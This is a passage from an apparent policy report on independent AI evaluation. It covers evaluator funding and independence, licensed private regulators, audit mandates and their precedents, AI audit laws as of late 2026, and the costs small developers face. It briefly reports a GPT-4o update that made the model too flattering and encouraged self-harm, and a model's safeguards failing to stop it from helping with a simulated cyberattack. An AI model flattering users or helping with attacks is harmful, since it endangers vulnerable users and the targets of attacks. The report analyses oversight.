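Government funding avoids the bias that can arise when developers pay their evaluators, though a minister who wants a national AI company to succeed may not welcome bad news either. Governments can also struggle to match private salaries and may take months to approve spending. They are better placed to fund basic tests that can be used on many models for years than to pay for an extra team two weeks before a release.

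**Assigned auditors** need no public money beyond the cost of running the scheme. The body that assigns them must also set a realistic fee. A fee that is too low would recreate one of Gujarat's original problems, and one that is too high would give auditors a reason to lobby for unnecessary audits.

### Does philanthropy solve the problem?

Donors freed METR from needing developers' fees, but donors can have ties to AI companies too. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) traced the funding and staff links of the twelve organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum. He alleges that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, that the charities create and support evaluators, and that staff move between all three. For example, the head of Guidelight, which develops AI standards, previously advised OpenAI and ran a programme at a philanthropic funder.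 Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if oil company owners funded charities that paid for oil company inspectors.

The test in METR's conflict-of-interest policy is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would trust an assessment materially less. Funding from a donor whose fortune may rise with a developer's value raises a real concern under that test, because the evaluator might hesitate to publish something that could sharply reduce that value.

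However, Bak-Coleman doesn't identify any finding distorted by donors, and says his point is more about structure and public trust than anyone's intentions. METR has published criticism of both Anthropic and OpenAI, which is some evidence that it isn't simply lenient toward AI companies. Donors might also create the opposite bias by rewarding alarming findings. Much of this money comes from people connected with effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good, and many of them give because they fear AI could cause a catastrophe.

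Evaluators can disclose donors' holdings in AI companies, draw money from donors with different interests and require a waiting period between jobs. These steps are more practical than cutting every link with the industry, which would exclude many of the people who understand frontier models. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods both for people who leave developers to become auditors and for auditors who join developers. Two evaluators with different kinds of funding would also provide a check on each other, since a finding both reported would be hard to blame on either one's donors.

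### Private regulators that compete

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) makes a more ambitious proposal, which would keep competition between private evaluators but change what they compete for. Governments would set the results they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Every AI company in a given field would have to hire a licensed regulator, but could choose among them and switch. The regulator could write detailed rules, inspect the company and impose fines. For example, a government might set a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars and let each regulator work out how its clients should meet it.

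In this design, regulators would compete on cost and convenience, while the licence would guarantee a minimum quality. The government would test each regulator's results and suspend or revoke the licence of any that fell short. It would then oversee perhaps five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies. Clark and Hadfield hope the profits would attract technical experts whom public agencies can't afford.

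Reliable evaluation depends on government oversight. Clark and Hadfield blame weak oversight for the failures of the credit rating agencies, whose approval became necessary for selling many bonds while courts and regulators largely protected them from liability. New rules don't always fix this. Central Banking's *Credit rating agency failures continue despite EU reforms, paper finds* reports on a study of 12,469 asset-backed securities issued before and after the European Union tightened its rules.

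Aviation is another cautionary example. One American inspector was responsible for nearly 400 people who did safety certification work on the government's behalf, and reviewed the work of nine of them in the 2014 fiscal year. That is about 2%, compared with the 20% of readings re-checked in Gujarat.

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses game theory to work out how a government should pay such regulators. In its model, a regulator first decides whether to invest in good methods, which costs it 1 unit. AI companies observe the choice and then decide whether to take safety precautions. The important case is when companies take precautions only if the regulator is good enough to catch them skipping them.

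A government could pay a **bounty** each time a regulator catches unsafe behaviour. Or it could pay every regulator and take the money back from any that miss unsafe behaviour, which Bova and colleagues call a **vigilant** incentive. With a payment of 1.2 units, and a poor regulator that never catches anything, the results are:

| Payment | Good regulator's profit | Poor regulator's profit |
|---|---|---|
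| Flat fee, never withdrawn | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Bounty | −1 | 0 |
| Vigilant | 0.2 | 0 |

Bounties fail because they pay a regulator only for catching unsafe behaviour, which a good regulator deters. The regulator then bears the cost of good methods and earns nothing, so it stops investing in them and companies become unsafe again. Vigilant payments reward deterrence, so the regulator is better off doing good work whenever the payment exceeds the extra cost.

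Bova and colleagues warn that a reputation system could act like a cash bounty if it gave the highest ratings to regulators that exposed the most unsafe behaviour. An evaluator that looked hard and found little could be doing excellent work, but funders who judge evaluators by their most dramatic discoveries would discourage such work.

The model assumes that the government finds out when a regulator has missed something. Suppose instead that it finds out with probability d. A poor regulator then keeps its payment g with probability 1 − d, and good work pays only if:

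g × d > 1

With a 20% chance of discovery, the payment would have to be more than five times the extra cost of good work. This simple extension of the model leaves out the future income that a regulator would lose with its licence, but it shows why spending less on oversight may require paying auditors more.

If vigilant payments are too generous, however, regulators keep investing even where the risks are low, and slow down companies that society would prefer to move faster. When Bova and colleagues modelled direct government regulation with equally good detection, it deterred more unsafe behaviour but caused more of this overregulation. These results come from assumed values, not data, and the simulations had 50 regulators and 50 AI companies.

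Frontier AI has few developers and few auditors. Clark and Hadfield themselves warn that two or three companies could not sustain a competitive market of regulators. A small market also weakens the threat to revoke an auditor's licence. If only two auditors could examine a frontier developer, removing one might leave half the industry without an audit, and both auditors would know it. Licensed competition suits the much larger number of companies that build products on frontier models better.

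## What happens when outside assessment becomes compulsory?

A government can make outside assessment compulsory much faster than anyone can train the assessors. The European Union did so for medical devices, and the United States did so for company accounts and defence contracts. In all three cases the authorities later postponed or relaxed the rules.

### Three older mandates

In 2017 the EU adopted stricter rules for medical devices. Makers of all but the simplest devices need a certificate from a notified body, an assessor approved by a national authority. Every notified body had to qualify again under the new rules, so the supply of assessors shrank as their work grew. More than 50 had operated under the old rules, but only about 20 had qualified by May 2021, when the new rules took effect after a one-year delay due to the pandemic.

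In January 2023 the European Commission counted 22,793 certificates issued under the old rules, of which 17,095 would expire between January and May 2024. By October 2022 notified bodies had received 8,120 applications under the new rules and issued 1,990 certificates. The Commission expected them to have issued only about 7,000 certificates by the deadline.

Notified bodies often charge several hundred euros an hour, and small manufacturers have few sales to spread the bill over. Some couldn't get an assessor, according to surveys by the industry association MedTech Europe. In March 2023 the EU postponed the deadlines to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for the rest. Manufacturers got the extra time only if they applied by May 2024 and signed an agreement with a notified body by that September. About 50 notified bodies had qualified by the end of 2024. A year later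 the Commission proposed further relief, including lower fees for small companies.

After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, the United States passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 404 requires a listed company's managers to assess its internal controls, the procedures that prevent and catch errors in its accounts. It also requires an outside auditor to give an opinion on those controls. Nearly 4,000 companies with at least $75 million of publicly held shares had to comply first, starting in November 2004.

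Accounting firms already audited these companies, so supply could grow faster than it did in Europe. But the largest firms still ran short of staff, and many smaller companies moved to smaller auditors. The Government Accountability Office found that median audit fees in 2004 were 1.14% of revenue at companies worth $75 million or less that had complied, compared with 0.13% at companies worth more than $1 billion.

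Regulators postponed the requirement for an auditor's opinion several times for small companies, and Congress permanently exempted them in 2010. In 2007 regulators also let auditors concentrate on the riskiest controls. A Securities and Exchange Commission study found that the average cost of complying then fell from $2.87 million to $2.33 million a year.

The US defence department had almost no assessors in January 2020, when it published a cybersecurity certification scheme with five levels, all requiring an outside assessment. It withdrew that version in November 2021, cut the levels to three and let many contractors assess themselves. The final rules took effect only in November 2025, with outside certification due to start a year later and full coverage in 2028.

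The department estimated that 76,598 contractors would eventually need an outside certificate, renewed every three years. Fewer than 100 assessment firms were authorised when the rules took effect. Even 100 firms would each have had to complete about 255 assessments a year, or more than one every working day. The department estimated that an assessment would cost a small contractor about $105,000, or 89% of the $118,000 it estimated for a far larger one. Neither figure includes the cost of the security improvements themselves.

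### The AI rules so far

None of the main AI rules yet compels a developer to hire an outside assessor. The table gives their position in early December 2026.

| Rule | Who it covers | What it requires | When | Must the assessor have a licence? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 | Auditors that want IVO status | Proof of expertise and independence, then a yearly report | Criteria due 1 May 2027 | State designation, which is optional | Signed |
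| California's AB 1405 | Auditors who check compliance with state law | Registration and rules on independence | Registry due 1 December 2027; ban on unregistered auditors from 1 January 2029 | Registration only | Signed |
| FRONTIER Act | Developers above revenue and spending thresholds | A yearly audit, plus continuous assessment of the largest | First audit within a year of enactment | Yes for continuous assessment, no for the yearly audit | Bill, under revision |
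| EU code of practice | Signatories with the most capable models | Outside evaluation, with exceptions | For each model | No, but evaluators must be qualified | Voluntary, in use |
| White House accord | Six companies | An external auditor | Hired by 31 December 2026 | No | Voluntary |

**California's laws** regulate auditors rather than developers. Under SB 813 (final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026), a state agency will set criteria for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs). An IVO may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, but the payment may not depend on the result. AB 1405, the auditor registration law summarised in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), bars an auditor from seeking a job with a client during the audit. It covers audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so it may not cover tests of a model's abilities that no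 state law requires.

The laws set deadlines of January 2028 for the IVO criteria and January 2029 for the registry. Governor Gavin Newsom brought both forward in an executive order on 18 September, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026).

California is organising the supply of auditors before creating much demand for them. BSA, a software industry group, called SB 813 premature for this reason. The law does give companies one incentive to be audited, because a court may treat an audit as relevant, though not conclusive, when somebody sues over harm from a model. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) suggests that an audit could count in the company's favour.

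The incentive is weakest for small developers. Suppose a large company faces a 5% chance of having to pay $100 million in damages, an expected loss of $5 million. A $300,000 audit is worth buying if it reduces that loss by more than 6%. A company with only $2 million of assets can't lose more than $2 million, so its expected loss is $100,000, and even complete protection would be worth less than the audit. (All these figures are invented.)

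Newsom's order also convened four experts, including Gillian Hadfield, co-author of the proposal for licensed private regulators. The group, which reported on 18 November, wants compulsory independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the state would license auditors and might assign them to developers, much as Gujarat assigns pollution auditors to factories.

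The group also proposed funding a public computing service through a surcharge on the fees AI companies pay auditors. If audits stayed voluntary, the surcharge would discourage companies from buying them. These are only recommendations, but legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised quick action on incident reporting and shutdown powers.

The FRONTIER Act would require outside assessment for two tiers of developer. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a "large" frontier developer is one that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, earned over $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past 36 months. It would need a yearly audit of whether it follows its own published safety framework. A "very large" developer, with over $5 billion of revenue and at least $10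 billion of spending, would also have to retain a licensed IVO. The IVO would judge whether the company's safeguards are adequate and would have access to unredacted records at any time.

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), an IVO would also lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had failed to act on its advice. Developers that break the rules could pay up to $1 million per violation per day.

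In September, the bill was still with a House committee, and its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a November hearing (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The original version would have stopped states from adding their own audit requirements, but on 19 November its Democratic sponsor, Trahan, published an outline that would let stricter state laws stand. The full revised text was not yet public at the end of November (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*). Unless Congress passes the bill before its term ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

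**The EU's code of practice** for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. NPR reports that the Act itself recommends outside evaluators but doesn't require them. Koivula and Tlaie point out that the code lists situations in which independent assessments are required. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, and Meta has refused.

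The code's safety chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. A signatory must have qualified outsiders evaluate the model for each systemic risk. It can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed. It can also proceed without outsiders if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

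The second exception keeps a shortage of evaluators from blocking every release, a risk that arose under the medical device rules. But it also rewards a developer for a half-hearted search, since an offer with a low fee and tight limits on publication might attract no evaluators.

Small firms get simpler ways to comply. The code also lets companies with fewer than 250 staff, and "small mid-caps" with fewer than 750, ask the EU's AI Office for support or resources to arrange outside evaluation, though it doesn't promise that the office will pay. Few companies of that size train models above the threshold. Under the Commission's guidelines, a firm that modifies someone else's model normally takes on the original developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

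**The White House accord** is the shortest of the texts, a single page signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. President Trump called it "morally binding", according to CNBC. It does not license auditors or penalise companies that miss the deadline. A company could keep its promise by hiring an auditor in December for a shallow review the following summer.

### How much work would the rules create?

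An estimate starts with the number of companies covered. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, quotes a supporter as saying that the act covers only a "handful of companies". Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) named Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind as covered by a June draft that had a different threshold. Adding Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia gives eight companies, and a few Chinese developers that sell in the United States could bring the total to twelve.

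The table assumes that a yearly audit takes 1.25 person-years, about as much expert time as $300,000 buys. It also assumes that each continuous assessment takes a team of six, the size of METR's team at Anthropic, or twelve in the high case. The prices broadly follow Brundage and colleagues' estimates for their assurance levels, except for the $10 million in the high case, which allows for the larger team.

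| Assumption or result | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers that need a yearly audit | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Those that also need continuous assessment | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Price of a yearly audit | $300,000 | $500,000 | $600,000 |
| Price of continuous assessment, per year | $2 million | $5 million | $10 million |
| **Assessors needed** | **29** | **46** | **111** |
| **Total spending per year** | **$9 million** | **$34 million** | **$87 million** |

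The EU code adds evaluations of individual models for four systemic risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Suppose developers release 30 frontier models a year and half qualify for the exemption for similarly safe models. The other 15 would need 60 evaluations, one for each risk. If two people spend 20 business days on each evaluation, the work would take about 11 person-years, some of which would overlap with the American assessments.

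The accord creates even less work. Six audits of the shallowest kind would take 7.5 person-years, although a shared deadline could still produce a queue.

In the middle case, all these rules together would require about 65 experienced people, which is more than METR's entire staff but tiny compared with the demand for medical device or defence certificates. Because evaluators specialise, the shortage is worse than it looks from the total. Fifteen biological evaluations of 20 business days each would take one team 300 working days, more than there are in a year.

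The number of assessors needed depends mostly on how many companies a rule covers. If California required testing for 500 companies (an invented number) and each test took 1.25 person-years, the work would require 625 assessors working for a year. Lawmakers can probably find enough people to examine the largest developers within a few years, but not enough to examine every developer at the same depth.

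### Do mandates build a market or produce paperwork?

Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that helped to draft the FRONTIER Act, argues that licensing will create a competitive market of verifiers whose methods improve with the technology. The estimates above suggest there would be little competition at the top of the market. With the fixed cost assumed earlier, Sutton's formula gives room for two sellers in the middle case and four in the high case. The law would at least make verifiers' income more reliable, because developers could no longer cancel assessments altogether.

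A mandate could do more to give evaluators access and time. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. SecureBio agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra model and received four. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, blames the companies' bargaining power and wants laws that specify how extensive evaluations must be. The FRONTIER Act's right to unredacted records would meet part of this demand and cost far less than training new staff.

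The opposing argument is that companies will do the least the law allows. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public. Matt O'Shaughnessy, who co-wrote it, said in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that an assessment done only to satisfy the law makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes inside a company.

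A 2021 New York City law requires employers to have automated hiring tools audited for bias. Researchers who checked 391 employers in 2024 found audit reports from only 18. The law covers tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the other 373 broke the law or concluded that it didn't apply to them.

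The Sarbanes-Oxley Act required auditors to assess listed companies' financial controls, and in the first year they reported serious weaknesses at about one company in six. Companies couldn't exempt themselves, and a new public board inspected the auditors. Peter Iliev's *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (2010) compared companies on either side of the $75 million public float threshold for compliance. It found that compliance led companies to report earnings more conservatively, but that its costs outweighed its benefits for small companies' shareholders.

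So a mandate can produce real scrutiny if its scope is clear and someone checks the auditors. By that standard, the FRONTIER Act's yearly audit is weaker than its continuous assessment. The auditor checks whether a company follows its own framework, so the company can make the audit easier to pass by promising less. Federal minimum requirements would limit this, but nobody has written them yet. The continuous assessment is harder to satisfy with paperwork because the IVO judges whether the safeguards are good enough.

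Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, believes strong legal requirements can prevent tests done for show. Under current California law, however, a developer that does not want a serious audit can decline to buy one.

### Phasing, tiers and provisional accreditation

**Phased deadlines** help if supply grows in the meantime. Let C be the number of assessors available now, D the number needed and g their yearly growth rate. Supply catches up after:

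t = ln(D/C) / ln(1 + g)

Suppose 20 experienced evaluators are free to take on new work and the FRONTIER Act needs 46. Reaching 46 would take 14 months if their number doubles every year, about two years if it grows by 50% a year, and nearly four years if it grows by 25%. The 20 and the growth rates are guesses, but only the fastest rate comes close to meeting the bill's one-year deadline for the first audits.

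The order of the steps matters as much as the dates. In June the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised OpenAI's blueprint for federal regulation because it listed duties, including third-party audits, without stating what had to be in place first. The government has to publish audit criteria before anyone can audit against them, and license the IVOs before developers can hire them.

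Postponing a deadline can also discourage preparation. Small American companies that waited out the delays to Section 404 never had to get the auditor's opinion, while those that prepared early wasted their money. The EU's extension for medical devices was better designed because it helped only manufacturers that had applied and found an assessor. An AI law could likewise give more time to a developer that had signed a contract with an evaluator but was waiting for the work to begin.

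Tiered duties are the most helpful option for small developers. At the lower FRONTIER threshold, a company spends an average of $333 million a year on AI development, and a $500,000 audit costs 0.15% of that. For a developer that spends $5 million a year, even a $300,000 audit would cost 6% of that. Exempting small companies from the deepest audits therefore saves them a great deal and leaves most frontier development covered.

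Thresholds can give companies a reason to stay small. A 2009 study by Gao, Wu and Zimmerman found that some companies below the Sarbanes-Oxley threshold invested less and paid out more cash to shareholders, apparently to remain below it. This is unlikely to be a serious problem when crossing the threshold costs 0.15% of a developer's spending.

A bigger weakness is that the FRONTIER Act lets officials raise its thresholds but not lower them. A model that costs $1 billion to develop today may cost a small company far less in a few years, and could be just as dangerous. Officials would then need a new law to bring it into the audit tier.

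**Provisional accreditation** lets assessors start work before they have met every requirement. The American defence scheme gives newly authorised assessment firms 27 months to obtain full accreditation. Contractors can also get a conditional certificate if they meet at least 80% of the requirements, and must then fix the rest within 180 days. The EU instead made its notified bodies requalify before they could issue any new certificates, which is a large part of why it ran short of assessors.

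In AI, a provisional licence could cover a single subject, such as biological risk, and expire after two years. A second team could repeat a larger share of a provisional evaluator's tests than of a fully licensed one's. The FRONTIER Act already has a similar provision, which lets an IVO subcontract specialised work while remaining responsible for it. A small group like SecureBio could then contribute without building all the capacity a full licence would require.

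The danger is that weak assessors enter the market and stay. Faveri, Auld and Renckens (2024), in *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom*, warn that organisations that sell auditors' credentials may compete by making them quicker and cheaper to obtain. They recommend that governments set minimum training requirements. A provisional licence also needs a training minimum, and an expiry date that officials are willing to enforce even if doing so leaves a developer without an auditor.

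All three remedies depend on a public office that can license assessors, inspect their work and adjust deadlines. The FRONTIER Act would give a new Under Secretary of Commerce 180 days to write the licensing rules. But the act does little to establish the office that would implement it, a problem raised in *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*.

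## How can small developers obtain safety capacity?

Exempting small developers from audit laws saves them money but doesn't show whether their models are safe. A small developer that wants outside scrutiny still has to find a way to pay for it. The table uses Brundage and colleagues' estimates of $450,000 for AAL-1 (the midpoint of their range) and $1 million for AAL-2 (their minimum), the two shallowest levels of audit.

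| Annual revenue | AAL-1 audit as a share of revenue | AAL-2 audit as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 9% | 20% |
| $50 million | 0.9% | 2% |
| $500 million | 0.09% | 0.2% |
| $5 billion | 0.009% | 0.02% |

For the price of the cheaper audit, a company with $5 million of revenue could hire three engineers, assuming each costs $150,000. A company with one model and 20 employees might pay less, because the auditors would have fewer documents to read and fewer people to interview. But the saving may be small, as the US defence department expected for its cybersecurity assessments.

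Some small developers can afford an evaluation but still can't find an evaluator. Evaluators with limited staff give priority to the most capable models, which makes sense for public safety but puts small developers last. Since METR and the government institutes charge nothing, a small developer can't get priority by offering to pay.

A small developer that buys an audit also needs staff to act on the findings. Suppose, for illustration, that an audit lists twelve weaknesses and each takes one engineer a month to fix. A frontier developer can assign twelve engineers and finish in a month. A company with one engineer to spare needs a year, and by then it may have replaced the audited model.

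Small developers also have less bargaining power than large ones. NPR describes large AI companies as having more power than the outside evaluators they work with. A small developer lacks this advantage because an evaluator can easily do without its business. It has equally little leverage over the company whose model it builds on, so it can't insist on seeing that company's internal test results.

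### What small and open-weight developers do now

Most of the public evidence concerns open-weight developers, many of which are not small. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews the documentation of ten popular model families released in 2025, each from a different organisation. The documentation for six mentions selecting training data for safety, sometimes in only a sentence or two. Only the documentation for OpenAI's gpt-oss reports tests of what happens when somebody deliberately retrains the model to cause harm. None of the documentation mentions training the model to resist such tampering or releasing it in stages.

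The six that mentioned data selection came from Alibaba, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. The other four came from DeepSeek, LG, Z.ai and a Chinese university group. This suggests money helps, though a company may do safety work without writing about it.

A larger count suggests that money alone doesn't ensure safety testing. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Only 31 models had their own published safety result, and only nine had one by launch. The companies include Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, which could easily afford the tests. They may have tested privately, and SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers.

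DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* found no mention of safety testing in the model's documentation, and noted that outsiders could not tell whether DeepSeek had skipped the tests or withheld the results.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, grades developers twice a year. Its *AI Safety Index* (2025) found a substantial gap between the top three companies and a second group that included xAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba. *AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴* (민, 2026) reported that in July 2026 Anthropic came first with a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and the French developer Mistral each got an F.

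Mistral, which came last, objected that the index penalises open-weight models. According to Boursorama's *Mistral dernier d'un classement sur la gestion des risques IA*, the company told AFP that its customers decide how to adjust and deploy its models and can build the safety controls they need. That is a reasonable answer for a bank with its own engineers, but a criminal who downloads the model won't build any controls. Openness doesn't fully explain the ranking, because Z.ai also releases open weights and came fifth. The grades partly measure willingness to disclose, and NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* says that Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek did not answer the institute's survey.

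Closed models also do better in tests of the models themselves. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, December 2026) reported large differences in how leading models behave as autonomous agents, with open-weight models doing worst.

Few small developers publish how many people work on safety, so staffing is harder to compare. A 40-person company that assigned 5% of its staff to safety would have only two people to cover biology, cyberattacks, deception and all other risks. By comparison, METR has six people studying Anthropic alone.

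### What a developer inherits

Instead of training a model, many small companies build a product on a **hosted model**, which runs on its owner's computers and which they use through a paid account. These companies inherit some of the owner's safeguards. A company that trains a model or works from downloaded weights inherits much less.

| Small developer | Safeguards it inherits | Safety work left to do |
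|---|---|---|
| Builds on a hosted model | The owner's safety training, filters, misuse monitoring and later fixes | Test its own product, including the data and tools it gives the model |
| Modifies downloaded weights | The safety training, which its changes may weaken | Retest the modified model, then add filters and monitoring |
| Trains and releases its own weights | None | Train the model to be safe, and test how it behaves if users remove the safeguards |

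The owner of a hosted model can also withdraw a bad version. OpenAI did this in 2025 after an update made GPT-4o too flattering and outside testers found that it encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, which users download more than three million times a month, because nobody can recall the downloaded copies.

The safeguards that come with a hosted model don't cover everything a small company adds to it. A model that passed its owner's tests as a chatbot may behave differently when a start-up lets it send payments. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure that test results mean much outside the specific settings of the test.

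Companies that modify downloaded weights often can't tell which safety behaviour came from the original model. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) examined model cards, the documents that developers publish to describe their models. Many contain general warnings, such as that the model may produce harmful content, but no details of how it was tested or when its safeguards fail. According to Casper and colleagues, retraining can weaken the original model's safety behaviour even when the company has no harmful purpose.

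Developers that train from scratch can remove dangerous material from the training data, a measure that puts small developers at almost no disadvantage. Casper and colleagues cite a filter that took less than 1% of the computing used to train the model, so a $200,000 training run would need less than $2,000 of filtering. The running cost is lower for smaller models, and the developer can copy a published method instead of inventing one. Filtering has clearly reduced models' knowledge of dangerous biology, but the cited filter also removed many harmless documents, and a different filter had little effect on gpt-oss.

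### Free tools and public testing

Free software is the cheapest route to safety capacity. Some tools, such as Inspect, are general, while others address problems specific to open weights. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) lets a developer compare a model before and after its safeguards are removed. If a small company rented eight chips for a week at $2.50 an hour each and assigned one engineer for 40 hours at $119 an hour, it would spend about $8,100, or 0.16% of revenue if its revenue were $5 million.

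The toolkit can't supply an experienced person to interpret the results. It also can't include the most sensitive test questions, since publishing them could help attackers and let developers train on the answers.

Government institutes have that expertise, and they can test downloadable weights without the developer's permission. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a joint British and American evaluation of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. In one of ten attempts, the model completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping with cyberattacks.

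Small developers could not easily pay for such a test, but the institutes chose Kimi K3 because it was among the strongest open models, and most small developers' models would not attract their attention. The American institute expanded its work with industry in May 2026, but Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) also describes this work as frontier testing. Testing after release is a further weakness, because the developer can't take back public weights if an institute finds a serious problem.

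### What came of the Scale AI agreement

A February 2025 agreement between Scale AI and the US AI Safety Institute was supposed to widen access to testing. The institute's voluntary tests had so far involved large companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. Under the agreement, Scale and the institute would design tests together, and Scale would run them for developers of any size. Scale said the tests might cover mathematics, reasoning and coding, and promised details for interested companies "in the coming weeks".

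The partnership has since concentrated on national security. Scale AI's *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation* (May 2026) proposes that outside evaluators build tests for the government and give it the findings. It presents the 2025 agreement as proof that this works, and does not mention small developers.

The first joint benchmark, DualChem, appeared in October 2026, 20 months after the announcement. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* uses the institute's latest name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. DualChem has 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it. They typically answered half the questions correctly, and the best model answered about 67% correctly. The models usually answered questions even when they recognised a possible harmful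 use.

The agreement has produced a useful test, but no small developer is publicly known to have received the promised service. Scale declined to discuss its other work with the institute, so some testing may have happened privately.

Small developers' models most likely went untested on DualChem because nobody was paying to test them. The government chose chemistry because it wanted to know about national security risks, and small developers' models rarely pose the greatest ones. But most of DualChem's cost probably came from having experts write the questions and people with doctorates review them, so running the 600 questions on one more model would be cheap. Scale keeps the questions secret, so small developers can't run the test themselves, but a modest public grant could pay Scale to run it for a few dozen of them.

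### Sharing, subsidising or insuring the cost

**Joint purchasing** lets companies with the same need split a fixed cost, as the German boiler owners did. A more recent example is Rx-360, a consortium of drug companies whose members can share the cost of auditing a common supplier. Small AI developers that build on the same open-weight model are in a similar position.

Suppose ten small developers that build on the same model jointly buy a $450,000 evaluation of it, and each spends another $30,000 testing its own changes. Each pays $75,000 in total, or 1.5% of revenue for a company with $5 million in revenue. The $30,000 figure is invented and could be far too low for a company that has changed the model heavily. The group also has to stop other developers from waiting for the results without contributing. It could keep the report private, but then the public would learn nothing from it.

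**Subsidies and vouchers** let developers choose their evaluator while taxpayers pay part of the bill. In 2013 the British government offered small businesses vouchers of up to £5,000 for outside cybersecurity advice, from a fund of £500,000, which was enough for only 100 vouchers at full value. At today's exchange rate and $119 an hour, £5,000 would pay for about 55 hours of an AI expert's time, which might cover a short review but not an audit.

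Paying half the cost of a $450,000 audit for 100 developers would take $22.5 million a year. If the number of evaluators didn't grow, much of that money could go to higher prices, because more buyers would be competing for the same people. A subsidy is more likely to add capacity if it pays for training evaluators or for tests that many developers can use. Vouchers also let developers choose their own evaluators, which creates a temptation to pick lenient ones.

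**Insurance tied to an audit** could make the audit pay for itself. An insurer can refuse cover to a company that hasn't passed an audit, or charge a lower premium to one that has. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, founded to insure AI agents, combines a safety standard, audits against it and insurance. *AI Governance through Markets* (Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) cites cyber insurance as a precedent, because cyber insurers reduce premiums for companies with good security and turn away some with poor security.

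They also give a formula that helps explain why a small developer's customers might want this:

RAV = E(X) − λσ(X)

The risk-adjusted value of buying an AI product is RAV = E(X) − λσ(X), where E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) is its standard deviation, and λ is how much the buyer dislikes uncertainty. Suppose a hospital with a λ of 0.3 expects to gain $1 million from a product, with a standard deviation of $2 million. The product is worth $400,000 to the hospital. If audited and insured software costs $100,000 more but halves the standard deviation, the value rises to $600,000. The hospital gains even though it pays more, so the developer can recover some of the audit's cost from its customers.

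The premium discount alone is unlikely to cover a full audit. If $10 million of cover costs 2% a year, the premium is $200,000, and a 25% discount saves $50,000. That might pay for a narrow review of one product. (All these insurance figures are invented.)

Insurers also struggle to price AI risk. Moreira Tomei and colleagues point out that many products depend on the same few models, so one fault could produce claims from hundreds of customers at once. An insurer's losses also stop at its policy limit, so an insurer that would pay at most $10 million has little financial reason to look for a danger that could cause $10 billion of damage.

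### Exemption

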